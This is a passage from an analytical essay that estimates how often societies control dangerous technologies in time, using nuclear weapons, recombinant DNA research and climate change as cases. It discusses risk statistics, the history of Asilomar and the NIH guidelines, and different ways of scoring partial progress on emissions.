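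These figures assume that countries stop trading food and adapt very little. The larger war uses 4,400 warheads, more than the 4,012 that SIPRI counts as deployed worldwide, so both sides would have to bring some out of storage. The most disputed assumption is the amount of soot. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to wash it out. Robock's group replied that Reisner's team had modelled an area with too little to burn and stopped the simulation too soon. Nobody can settle the dispute by experiment, and a 2025 report by the US National Academies found large uncertainties at every step from the fires to the food supply.

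Nuclear weapons rate as extreme because potential severity is based on the highest estimate that had serious expert support before control, and the 1984 figure exceeds a tenth of humanity in direct deaths alone. Without the famine, today's arsenals might not kill a tenth of humanity, which is now about 800 million people.

This rating doesn't account for how unlikely the war is, but the case would still belong in the count if it did. The usual adjustment is to multiply the deaths by the probability of war. Even at a risk of only 0.1% a year, the chance of war within a century is about 10%, and 10% of 1.15 billion is 115 million expected deaths, more than eleven times the inclusion threshold of 10 million.

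### How little eighty quiet years prove

If the risk of nuclear war is *r* in every year, and the years are independent, then the probability of *n* years without one is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

The table applies this to several levels of risk.

| Annual risk | Chance of 80 quiet years | Quiet years until the chance falls to 50% | Quiet years until it falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 67% | 138 | 598 |
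| 1% | 45% | 69 | 298 |
| 2% | 20% | 34 | 148 |
| 5% | 2% | 14 | 58 |

Eighty years without nuclear war would be likely if the annual risk were 0.5%, nearly as likely as not at 1%, and unsurprising even at 2%. The usual statistical standard rejects a hypothesis that gives the data less than a 5% chance, so this record rules out only risks above about 3.7% a year. But a risk of 1% a year is very dangerous if it continues, since it gives a 63% chance of nuclear war in the next century.

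The record does count against the most pessimistic predictions. In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. His prediction failed, but we can't tell from the record alone whether he overestimated the danger or people reduced it.

Nuclear weapons count as effectively controlled only if control has cut their expected harm to a tenth or less, and eighty years without nuclear war do not settle whether it has. Suppose the risk of war would have been 1% a year without control and is 0.1% with it. The chance of eighty years without war is 45% at the higher risk and 92% at the lower one. A forecaster who initially thought the two equally likely should now favour the lower risk by about two to one. Reaching 19 to one would take about 325 years without war.

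Published estimates leave the risk of nuclear war quite uncertain. In 2013 Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modelled the risk of a false alarm starting a war between the United States and Russia. Their median estimate was about 0.9% a year, with a range from about 0.02% to 7%. In a 2024 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing over 10 million people by 2045, or about 0.25% a year.

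The risk also varies from year to year. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president had put the chance of war in October 1962 at between one in three and even. At one in three, those two weeks carried about as much risk as forty years at 1% a year. Most of the quiet years may have been fairly safe, in which case the risk over the next eighty years depends mainly on how many such crises occur.

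### Who would be left to notice

Nobody can record a disaster that kills everybody. Nick Bostrom, Milan Ćirković and Anders Sandberg named this gap in the record the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. The first atomic bomb is an extreme example. Some Manhattan Project scientists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* explains that an experiment could not have tested this safely because a bad result would have left no survivors. The scientists had to rely on calculation. Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's laboratories, reportedly would have stopped at a risk of about three in a million, while the physicist Hans Bethe later said that ignition was impossible. Our survival is not evidence of which of them was right, if we take it for granted that someone is alive to consider the question.

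How much the shadow matters for nuclear war depends on how likely such a war is to leave no survivors. Let *w* be the probability of a nuclear war over the whole period, and *e* the probability that such a war leaves nobody. Given that somebody is alive to look back, the chance that they see a quiet record is

(1 − *w*)/(1 − *we*).

At a risk of 2% a year, *w* is 80% over eighty years. If no war could kill everybody, the chance of a quiet record is 20%, as in the table. If one war in ten would kill everybody, the chance rises only to 22%, and if half would, to 33%. Roughly 2 billion people survive even the larger war that Xia and Robock consider. On estimates like theirs, the observer problem only slightly weakens the evidence from survival.

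Some philosophers would make no correction. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. Leslie argued that the prisoner's survival is good evidence that they meant to miss, even though he would otherwise be dead. If Leslie is right, our own survival counts as ordinary evidence, and the formula discards some of it by assuming that the observers survived.

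If India and Pakistan had exchanged a few warheads in 1999, or the Soviet Union had used one against China in 1969, billions of people would have survived to record it. The record of small nuclear wars is therefore complete, with no observer problem, and it supports the idea that states hold back. In May 2025, for example, India attacked Pakistani bases that probably had nuclear roles, and SIPRI reports that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. The record is weaker evidence about a large war that begins with a false alarm. The alarms of 1979 and 1983 warned of attacks by one superpower on the other, so a mistaken response could have started a large war without a small one first.

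### Deterrence or luck

Several arguments support scoring the management of nuclear weapons as a success. Deterrence gives each nuclear state a strong reason not to attack another, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought deterrence so reliable that a gradual spread of the weapons might make the world safer. Nina Tannenwald has argued that a taboo also restrains leaders, since the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Vietnam against an enemy that could not retaliate in kind. Treaties slowed the spread of the weapons, and states cut the world's arsenals by more than four fifths.

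Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban crisis, came to believe that luck had prevented nuclear war. People who agree with him point out that deterrence depends on keeping weapons ready for use. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, by SIPRI's count. CFC producers closed their plants, and a lapse in enforcement would take years to do serious damage, whereas a lapse in deterrence could do it within hours. Deterrence therefore has to work every year, even under the least capable leaders.

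Deterrence also may not count as management. If any two states with nuclear weapons will fear each other, the restraint comes from the weapons, and societies can take credit only for the treaties, the safeguards and the taboo. A forecaster applying this success to another technology has to ask whether fear would also keep its owners from using it.

Nuclear weapons are better recorded as "too early to say" than as a success or a failure. The optimists are right that the risk has been lower than many people expected, but nobody has shown that control cut it tenfold, and the treaties that helped control it are lapsing. The record on climate change is also unfinished, though its harm is already building up. The safest convention is to leave both out of the main success rate, then show the rate with each scored as a success and as a failure. Of the four hazards examined earlier, only CFCs came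 under timely control, a rate of 25%. Adding nuclear weapons would raise the rate to 40% if they were scored as a success, or lower it to 20% if they were scored as a failure.

### One case or several

A writer can also change the rate by splitting the nuclear case, without learning anything new about how well societies manage danger. An optimist could treat the spread of weapons and the safety of nuclear reactors as separate hazards and score both as timely successes, while leaving nuclear war unfinished. The rate would rise from one in four to three in six. A pessimist might instead split off the arms race and North Korea's bomb, score both as failures, and get one in six.

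Reactors are a separate hazard because a reactor accident does not need a war, but they fall below the severity threshold. A 1982 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that the worst plausible accident would cause roughly 100,000 early deaths. It would take about a hundred such accidents in a century to reach the threshold of 10 million deaths. Lowering the threshold enough to include reactors would also let in many other industrial hazards.

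Proliferation has a better claim to be a separate case, since governments fought it with a dedicated treaty and inspectors. But it causes harm mainly by making nuclear war more likely, so counting both hazards counts the same deaths twice. It also isn't clearly a success by the standard used for the other cases. Kennedy feared between 11 and 16 new nuclear states by 1975, and today there are five more than in 1963. That is about a third to a half of what he feared, well above the standard of a tenth. The record looks better if danger is measured by the number of pairs of states that could fight each other, but about a fifth of the danger still remains, since today's nine nuclear states make 36 pairs and twenty would make 190. It makes more sense to treat nuclear weapons and their spread as one case.

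Researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons also draw on different parts of nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works and finds that some compare AI with the invention of the bomb, others with arms control, and others with the regulation of power stations. Researchers repeatedly point out that software is harder to track than uranium, that AI develops faster, and that private companies dominate AI, whereas states controlled nuclear weapons from early on. They also expect agreements on AI to be harder to verify, and see no shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. One work, however, argues that inspectors could verify agreements by tracking computer chips.

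The review still defends the analogy because a failed plan can be a useful warning and a radical proposal can widen the debate, even if the two technologies are very different. But neither use provides a frequency for a base rate. The review also mentions the "n=1 problem", which is that the nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can see how often a world that started the same way would have got through it.

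Nuclear weapons count as new in kind, since the physicist Leo Szilard was warning of atomic bombs in the 1930s, before anyone could build one. Onset was fast, because the first use came three weeks after the first test. One state made all the weapons in 1945, and Russia and the United States still hold almost 86% of the world's stock, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026). That share implies a concentration index of at least 3,700. The realised harm includes cancers from fallout as well as deaths from the 1945 bombings. The highest well-known estimate for fallout, by International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War in 1991, is about 2.4 million eventual deaths.

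Nuclear weapons were a new kind of hazard, with a fast onset and highly concentrated production. The hazard is confirmed. Its potential harm is extreme, and the harm so far has been serious but not catastrophic. It is too early to say whether the hazard will eventually be controlled, or whether that will happen in time.

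## Recombinant DNA: a success only if the danger was real

The danger of recombinant DNA is in doubt, unlike that of nuclear weapons, which could clearly kill millions of people even though no nuclear war has happened. In 1974 biologists paused some of their own experiments. They then agreed on safety rules, and relaxed them over the following years as the work looked safer than they had feared. Optimists often count this as a dangerous technology that people controlled, but there was little to control if the technology was mostly harmless.

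### What biologists feared

In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's lab at Stanford, began preparing to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course in June 1971, her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread cancer genes among people. Berg dropped the experiment because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

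People had already been exposed to the virus itself. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) recounts that some early polio vaccine contained SV40 and that many recipients had antibodies to the virus. In 2002 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine still found the evidence too weak to say whether the contaminated vaccine had caused cancer. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025) reports that when Berg tested his own staff in 1973, all of them had antibodies to SV40, though none was ill. Ordinary laboratory practice was therefore not containing the virus.

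A second fear was that antibiotic resistance might spread from a laboratory strain to bacteria that cause disease. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer joined DNA from two drug-resistance plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass to each other, and got *E. coli* to copy the combined DNA. Boyer announced the work at a conference that June, and its chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences about the risk to laboratory workers and the public. Their letter is the first credible warning in a dated document.

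### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

Cohen soon received requests for plasmids, some from scientists planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*. In July 1974, the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The letter described the danger as a "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It had no legal force, but the National Library of Medicine says everyone complied.

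About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, with several lawyers and 16 journalists. Most agreed that research should resume under safeguards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, proposed four levels of containment to match four levels of estimated risk. Researchers would wear laboratory coats and not eat or smoke at the bench at the lowest level, and would work behind air locks and shower on the way out at the highest. Riskier experiments would also need bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues proposed postponing some experiments, including any that copied toxin genes or the DNA of highly dangerous microbes.

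The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. One working group had asked for a treaty banning any military use of genetically altered microbes, but David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told attendees that the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, writes that the Soviet Union had by then begun a weapons programme using recombinant DNA. He adds that nobody attended from Science for the People, a group of radical scientists who opposed genetic engineering, and that most molecular biologists took no part in the debate.

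### The rules and their relaxation

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the proposals into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines graded physical containment from P1 to P4 and biological containment from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which rarely settles in the human gut. EK2 required a weakened strain of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required feeding tests on animals to confirm the low survival rate.

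The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily, as Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. Congress considered bills to regulate the research, including one that would have stopped it until its risks had been assessed, but none became law.

Evidence of low risk soon followed. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and their chairman reported that inserting foreign DNA could not turn *E. coli* K-12 into a germ that could cause epidemics. Two years later NIH scientists published a direct test using polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. They put its complete DNA into weakened *E. coli*, then fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. The mice did not become infected. Critics replied that some of the purified DNA had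 caused infections when the team injected it, and that a test of one virus in one strain could not settle the question for every experiment.

NIH loosened the guidelines in 1978 and twice in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted most work with K-12, the strain that about 80% of studies used. Baltimore and a colleague proposed making all the guidelines voluntary, but in 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

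### Danger, false alarm or good method

Later evidence supports the claim that recombinant DNA posed a real danger, at least in microbes that already cause disease, but not the claim that biologists prudently managed that danger at Asilomar. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice added a single gene to mousepox virus, and the altered virus killed mice that vaccination should have protected. The Soviet programme also shows that governments thought the technique could make better weapons. Weapons were left out of the Asilomar meeting, however, and the mousepox result surprised the researchers a quarter of a century after the guidelines.

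The fears about tumour genes in gut bacteria look more like a false alarm. In their editorial *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) call the fears of monstrous microbes "greatly overstated", although they consider the guidelines a success. AI Impacts quotes Berg saying in 2015 that his committee had privately believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that nobody could say the risk was zero.

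If it was a false alarm, it did fairly little harm. The pause lasted about seven months, and American regulators approved human insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local rules around Boston even helped the biotechnology industry establish itself there. The political harm was greater. Fredrickson, NIH director at the time, describes half a decade of angry hearings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court. At an earlier, smaller Asilomar meeting in 1973, the Yale virologist Francis Black had also warned that precautions would slow cancer research. He thought that even five or ten laboratory deaths might be acceptable given the lives that research could save.

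On a third reading, the biologists succeeded because they paused, investigated and adjusted the rules, which was right whether or not the danger was real. Berg took roughly this view in 2007, when he said that they had overestimated the risks but had no data to go on. The Asilomar statement had said that its risk ratings should go up or down with experience. NIH built this into its 1978 guidelines, which required it to publish proposed changes and discuss them in open meetings. It also added six non-biologists to the committee that reviewed the changes. I find this reading the most convincing of the three, but the method worked less well once researchers were racing each other. Yi notes that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules while trying to clone the insulin gene.

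### What each reading does to the count

If recombinant DNA was a real danger that people controlled, the rate of timely control rises from one in four (25%) to two in five (40%). If it was a false alarm, it doesn't belong among the hazards, and the rate stays at 25%.

The third reading also leaves the rate at 25%, because responding sensibly to a warning is different from controlling a hazard. A forecaster could count sensible responses instead, but would then have to include every credible warning, whether or not the danger was real. That would require cases like those in the European Environment Agency's study of 88 alleged false alarms.

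The definition of timely control has the same difficulty because it divides the harm before control, *H*, by the potential severity, *P*. If the danger was real and no harm occurred, *H*/*P* is zero and control was timely, but if there was never any danger, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

A forecaster who is unsure can weight the two rates. If *q* is the probability that the danger was real and the precautions controlled it, the expected rate is

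*q* × 40% + (1 − *q*) × 25%.

If *q* is 10%, this is 26.5%. So for someone who shares Berg's later view of the risks, the case should change the estimated success rate very little, however well the biologists behaved.

### Why "no harm followed" can't settle it

The absence of harm while the precautions were in force is consistent with both a harmless technology and a dangerous one under good control. Suppose a forecaster first considers the two equally likely, and gives a real danger a 10% chance of causing visible harm within a decade despite the precautions. After a decade without visible harm, the probability that the danger was real falls only from 50% to 47%.

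The record after NIH lifted the precautions is much more informative. If each ordinary experiment with K-12 had a one in 10,000 chance of starting an outbreak, there would be only about a one in 22,000 chance of seeing no outbreaks in 100,000 experiments, and laboratories have surely done many more than 100,000 since 1981. This is good evidence that routine gene splicing in K-12 doesn't cause epidemics. It is weaker evidence about cancer, since a small rise decades later would be hard to trace to a laboratory. It is almost no evidence about dangerous pathogens, because NIH kept its restrictions on those.

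It is fair to ask for confirmation even of a hazard that people stopped before it did any harm, because a hazard can be confirmed without a disaster. Scientists confirmed the danger from CFCs by measuring chlorine and ozone over the Antarctic, long before most of the expected skin cancers could occur. The polyoma experiment could similarly have confirmed a danger from recombinant DNA, but the live bacteria infected no mice.

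The Possibility Principle excludes cases where the harm was impossible. Recombinant DNA is still a doubtful case rather than an irrelevant one, because the tests made the original fears improbable without ruling them out, and the mousepox result showed that some gene transfers are dangerous. It should therefore be listed as "unconfirmed".

### A small field with little money at stake

Even if the danger was real, biologists had unusually favourable conditions for controlling it. In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of the people who ran them knew each other. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme that cut the DNA, and Cohen had the most useful plasmid. NIH funded the vast majority of the projects and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. Concentration was high because the few funders could have stopped most of the work, although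 counting laboratories instead would make it low.

Companies also had little money to lose. DuPont and Ethyl already had factories and customers when the warnings came, whereas nobody had yet put recombinant DNA to practical use, according to the Asilomar statement. But commercial interest was growing. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. A pause might have been much harder to arrange five years later.

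The hazard was probably of a new kind. Scientists had long caught diseases in laboratories, but nobody had documented harm from a microbe with genes from an unrelated species, and no law or agency clearly covered such microbes. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that public worry about "genetic engineering" was already widespread in the early 1970s, but much of it was about redesigning people.

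Potential severity is mostly guesswork, because the early warnings didn't estimate a death toll. Cancer now kills about 10 million people a year, so a lasting 1% increase in those deaths would add 10 million over a century and meet the threshold for global harm. An infection confined to laboratory workers would fall far short of it.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be made from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might evade them, and most of the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check could not attack it. The scientists feared lethal infections in people, animals and plants, but thought that building such a cell was at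 least a decade away.

Like the Berg letter, the warning came from researchers in the field, some of whom had hoped to make mirror cells themselves, and it came before anyone had invested much money. But the biologists of 1974 asked for a pause until they could assess the danger, whereas the 2024 group wants nobody to make mirror bacteria unless strong evidence shows that they would be safe. Researchers can study how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, which the group did not object to making. But regulators can't relax the rules step by step and watch what happens, as NIH did, because one escaped cell that could multiply in the wild might be impossible to recall.

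If everyone follows the advice, the danger may never be confirmed. Optimists could then cite mirror life as a catastrophe averted, and sceptics could cite it as a scare over a danger that never existed. It is too early to judge the case.

Recombinant DNA was a new kind of hazard, and its production was highly concentrated when counted by funder. The possible harm ranged from serious to global, but the actual harm has been low, with no catastrophe so far. An epidemic would have developed quickly, and cancer slowly. No one has confirmed that the hazard was real. If it was, control was both timely and eventual, at least for laboratory accidents.

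## Climate change: many emitters and no final result

The outcome of recombinant DNA research is known, though it is still disputed whether the research was ever dangerous. Scientists have confirmed that climate change is dangerous, but its outcome is still open. Governments haven't brought it under control, since emissions are close to a record, but projected warming is lower than it was a decade ago. A forecaster has to decide how to count that partial progress in the base rate.

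### From the first theory to the Paris Agreement

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide (CO₂) in the air would warm the Earth by 5 to 6°C. He expected the change to take many centuries and later wrote that people would enjoy the milder climate, so his paper doesn't count as a warning. In 1958 Charles David Keeling began measuring CO₂ on a Hawaiian volcano, and within a few years he showed that it was rising.

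The first official warning came in November 1965. A panel of President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers, led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle, reported that burning fossil fuels might noticeably change the climate by 2000 and that the changes could harm people. The panel did not suggest burning less fuel, and the only remedy it discussed was making the sea's surface more reflective.

Governments took another 27 years to agree on a treaty. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 gave industrial countries a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets, on average about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012, but only for industrial countries, and the United States never ratified it. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country promised to set its own target. Together they aimed to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to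 try for 1.5°C (Gulf News, *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables*, 2026). The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

### Emissions and projected warming

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the world's emissions with its targets in an *Emissions Gap Report*. The summary of the October 2026 edition, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of CO₂. That is 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, but the estimate could be off by 5.5 billion, so nobody can tell whether emissions have peaked. Growth has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

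The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that UNEP expects 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges, and 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. In December 2015, the research consortium Climate Action Tracker projected 3.6°C under the policies then in place and 2.7°C with the pledges. The projection under existing policies has therefore fallen by about 0.8°C, and the projection with pledges by about 0.1°C.

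The 0.8°C is a rough number because the two groups use different methods. UNEP puts the outlook at the time of Paris lower, at 3 to 3.5°C. Its projection for current policies fell from 3.1°C to 2.8°C between the 2024 and 2025 reports, but UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) attributes some of that year's progress to changes in method. In September 2026 a separate UNEP report gave 2.6°C for current policies, according to Argus Media. Differences of two or three tenths of a degree are too small to support a claim of success or failure.

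### Who would have to stop

Billions of people burn fossil fuels or buy things made with them. If all of them count as emitters, climate change is the least concentrated of the seven hazards. But nearly 200 governments could restrict the burning, and a much smaller group of companies and states extracts most of the fuel.

The think tank InfluenceMap runs a database, Carbon Majors, that traces emissions to the producers of the coal, oil, gas or cement responsible. In 2024 it linked 57 producers to 80% of the CO₂ from fossil fuels and cement between 2016 and 2022. In 2025 it linked 36 companies to half of such emissions in 2023. Campaigners often cite these figures as evidence that a few dozen companies control the problem.

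| Unit | Number behind about half of fossil CO₂ | Herfindahl index | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and firms that burn the fuel | hundreds of millions or more | near 0 | low |
| States where people burn it | 3 | about 1,300 | medium |
| Companies and states that produce it | 36 | under 1,000 | low |

Emissions are more concentrated by state than by producer. According to We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026), China emits 32% of the world's fossil CO₂, which alone adds 1,024 points to the index. China, the United States and India together emit about half. If the 57 producers were equal in size, they would contribute only 112 points. Treating all of China's coal mines as one producer adds roughly 500 more, which still leaves the index low. The national shares in 1965, when the first official warning came, give much the same result, because the United States then emitted about 30%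 of the total.

The rule is to count actors at the level where stopping the fewest would stop the harm, which for climate change is the state. The G20 countries, excluding the African Union, produce 76% of greenhouse gas emissions. But CFCs and leaded petrol were scored by company, so counting climate change by state makes it look easier to control than it would if it were scored the same way. The record should therefore give both ratings, low and medium.

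Neither index measures how easily others could replace a producer that stopped. The makers of CFCs had few potential rivals, but if 36 fossil-fuel companies closed tomorrow, prices would jump and other owners of coal and oil would have a strong reason to extract more. The governments of major producing countries would also have to restrain an industry they profit from, like China with tobacco. These countries, which include the United States and Saudi Arabia, supply 20–25% of the world's fossil fuels, according to Bill Hare of the think tank Climate Analytics in National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*.

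### Failure, or a fraction of a success

The simplest treatment is to score climate change as a failure, because emissions are far higher now than when the warning was given in 1965, 61 years ago. A forecaster needs only the date of the warning and the current level of emissions to do this. Counting climate change alongside CFCs, leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco gives one timely success in five, or 20%.

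Counting climate change as a failure before its final result is known biases the base rate towards pessimism. Anyone who scored CFCs in 1985, two years before the Montreal Protocol, would have counted them as a failure too.

A second option is to give climate change a fraction of a success. If *B* is the warming people projected before the effort, *W* the warming they project now and *G* the goal, the score is

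(*B* − *W*) / (*B* − *G*).

The same emissions give different scores depending on the temperatures chosen for *B*, *W* and *G*. With 3.6°C for *B*, 2.8°C for *W* and 1.5°C for *G*, the score is 38%. Changing the goal to 2°C raises it to 50%. With the goal at 1.5°C, the score is 71% if *W* is 2.1°C, the warming UNEP expects if governments keep every promise, including the net-zero targets. Under current policies, with *W* at 2.8°C, the score falls to 13% if *B* is 3°C, the low end of UNEP's range for the Paris period.

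The benchmark can also move. UNEP has given up on pathways that hold warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, and now measures progress against one that peaks at 1.7–1.8°C. Countries' pledges would leave a gap of 25 billion tonnes in 2035 against the old pathway and 16 billion against the new one. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist who helped write the UNEP report, warns that the smaller gap is not progress, because it shrank only when the benchmark got worse (Rogelj (2026)). Similarly, the gap between pledges and policies narrowed largely because UNEP dropped the American pledge from its calculations. A fractional score is worth using only if the forecaster fixes *B* and *G* in advance.

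Partial credit also has to apply to every case, because applying it selectively lets the analyst choose the resulting rate. Counting climate change as 0.38 of a success brings the total to 1.38 successes in five cases, or 28%. But asbestos consumption has fallen by four fifths since its peak, and counting that case as 0.8 of a success raises the rate to 44%.

### Progress against a world without policy

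Another way to measure partial success is to compare today's projection with one for a world that made no effort. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject, projected 3.7 to 4.8°C of warming by 2100 if countries made no further effort to cut emissions. This comparison is closer to how the other cases are scored, but it requires an assumption about how harm grows with temperature. The table gives the share of harm that a fall to 2.8°C would prevent.

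| Warming without further policy | If harm is proportional to warming | If harm rises with the square of warming |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7°C | 24% | 43% |
| 4.8°C | 42% | 66% |

Many economists think damage rises faster than temperature, which favours the right-hand column. Even in that column, no result is close to the 90% that effective control requires. If harm rises with the square of warming, preventing 90% of the harm from 4.8°C would require stopping warming at about 1.5°C.

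With this method, the more warming the baseline projects, the more policy appears to have prevented. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in 2020 that the highest-emission scenarios, which assumed a huge expansion of coal, had become increasingly implausible and that researchers should stop calling them business as usual. If coal was never going to grow that much, policy gets credit for preventing warming that would not have happened anyway. This is the same mistake as counting a false alarm as a success, except that the size of the error can vary.

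### What happens when unfinished cases drop out

Leaving climate change out until it ends introduces the worst bias of the four choices, although it seems the most cautious and needs no figures. Hazards that people control quickly soon become finished cases, while slow and difficult ones stay unfinished for decades. Excluding unfinished cases therefore selects hazards by response lag, which is part of the outcome.

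Leaving out open cases has an extreme effect on the rate of eventual control. Of the six confirmed hazards, people have brought CFCs and leaded petrol under control, while asbestos, tobacco, nuclear weapons and climate change are still open. Without the open cases, the success rate is two out of two. Any other list would also give 100%, because a hazard that still exists might be controlled later, and only a catastrophe that ended all hope of control could count as a failure. If the open cases count as "not yet", the rate is two in six, or 33%.

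Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends before every patient has recovered or died. They call the unfinished cases censored and keep them in the analysis, because a patient who is still ill after five years is evidence about how long recovery takes. A forecaster can do the same by asking how many hazards people controlled within a fixed time, such as 60 years from the first credible warning. Climate change has passed that mark, so it counts as not controlled in time, whatever happens later. Controlling CFCs took 22 years and controlling leaded petrol took about 70, while asbestos and tobacco have both gone more than 60 years without clear control. Only CFCs meet the limit, which gives a rate of one in five. This rate still leaves out nuclear weapons, because nobody can tell whether the existing controls are effective.

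A fixed period can't be used to score hazards younger than that. It also doesn't measure whether control was timely, which depends on how much harm occurred before the hazard was controlled. The rate of timely control is 25% without the two unfinished cases, nuclear weapons and climate change. It is 17% if both are scored as failures and 50% if both are scored as successes.

### Whether cheap clean energy counts as management

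Much of the improvement since 2015 comes from solar and wind power. Solar is growing seven times faster than forecasters assumed in 2015, according to Refresher's *Svět míří k oteplení až o 2,8 stupně*. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, estimates that growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles avoided about 500 million tonnes of CO₂ in 2026. We Demain reports that the avoided emissions offset two thirds of the increase rising energy demand would otherwise have caused. Forty countries cut their fossil emissions between 2016 and 2025 while their economies grew, up from 22 in the decade before.

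Luck only partly explains why solar panels became cheap. Their price has fallen by roughly 20% with each doubling of the total ever produced, so paying for early panels made later ones cheaper. From 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, partly to protect the climate, and Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the demand. China's government had other motives, including exports, cleaner city air and less dependence on imported oil.

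The credit can be divided in the same way as for leaded petrol and catalytic converters. Clean energy counts as management if governments bought it because of climate change, and as part of the baseline if it would have come anyway.

Nobody knows exactly how much of the fall in projected warming since 2015 would have happened without concern for the climate, but this affects the score less than the choice of goal does. Suppose clean energy produced half of the 0.8°C fall, and half of that would have happened anyway. Then 0.2°C of the fall belongs in the baseline, and the fractional score drops from 38% to 32%.

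Accidental falls in emissions should not count as successful management. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil CO₂ emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, but its coordinator, Pierre Friedlingstein, attributes about half of the drop to the war in Iran and the crisis in the Middle East. Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026) lists similar small dips in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998 and 2009, and emissions rose again after each one.

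### Scoring the case

In 1965, climate change was a new kind of hazard. Nobody had documented harm from a global change in the atmosphere, and no law plainly covered CO₂. Its onset was slow, since people burned coal on an industrial scale for more than a century before the damage became visible.

Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that warming of about 4°C would cause 83 million extra deaths by 2100, counting only the effects of temperature. Most of those deaths would come after 2065, when the century counted from the first official warning ends. Even without those later deaths, losing a quarter of 1% of world output each year from now until 2065 would cost about $11 trillion, which passes the threshold for global harm. The harm could be extreme if counted over a longer period. UNEP warns that warming may irreversibly collapse ice sheets, the Atlantic's main ocean circulation and the Amazon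 rainforest, according to Xinhua's *UNEP urges sustained action to cap global warming, avert climate breakdown* (2026).

Colin Carlson estimated in 2024 that climate change had killed about 4 million people since 2000, and he thought the true number was higher. Other damage would have to add $6 trillion for the harm to count as global rather than serious.

Timely control of climate change looks unlikely. It now depends on deep cuts in emissions and on removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO₂ from the air this century, and UNEP is unsure whether removal on that scale is possible.

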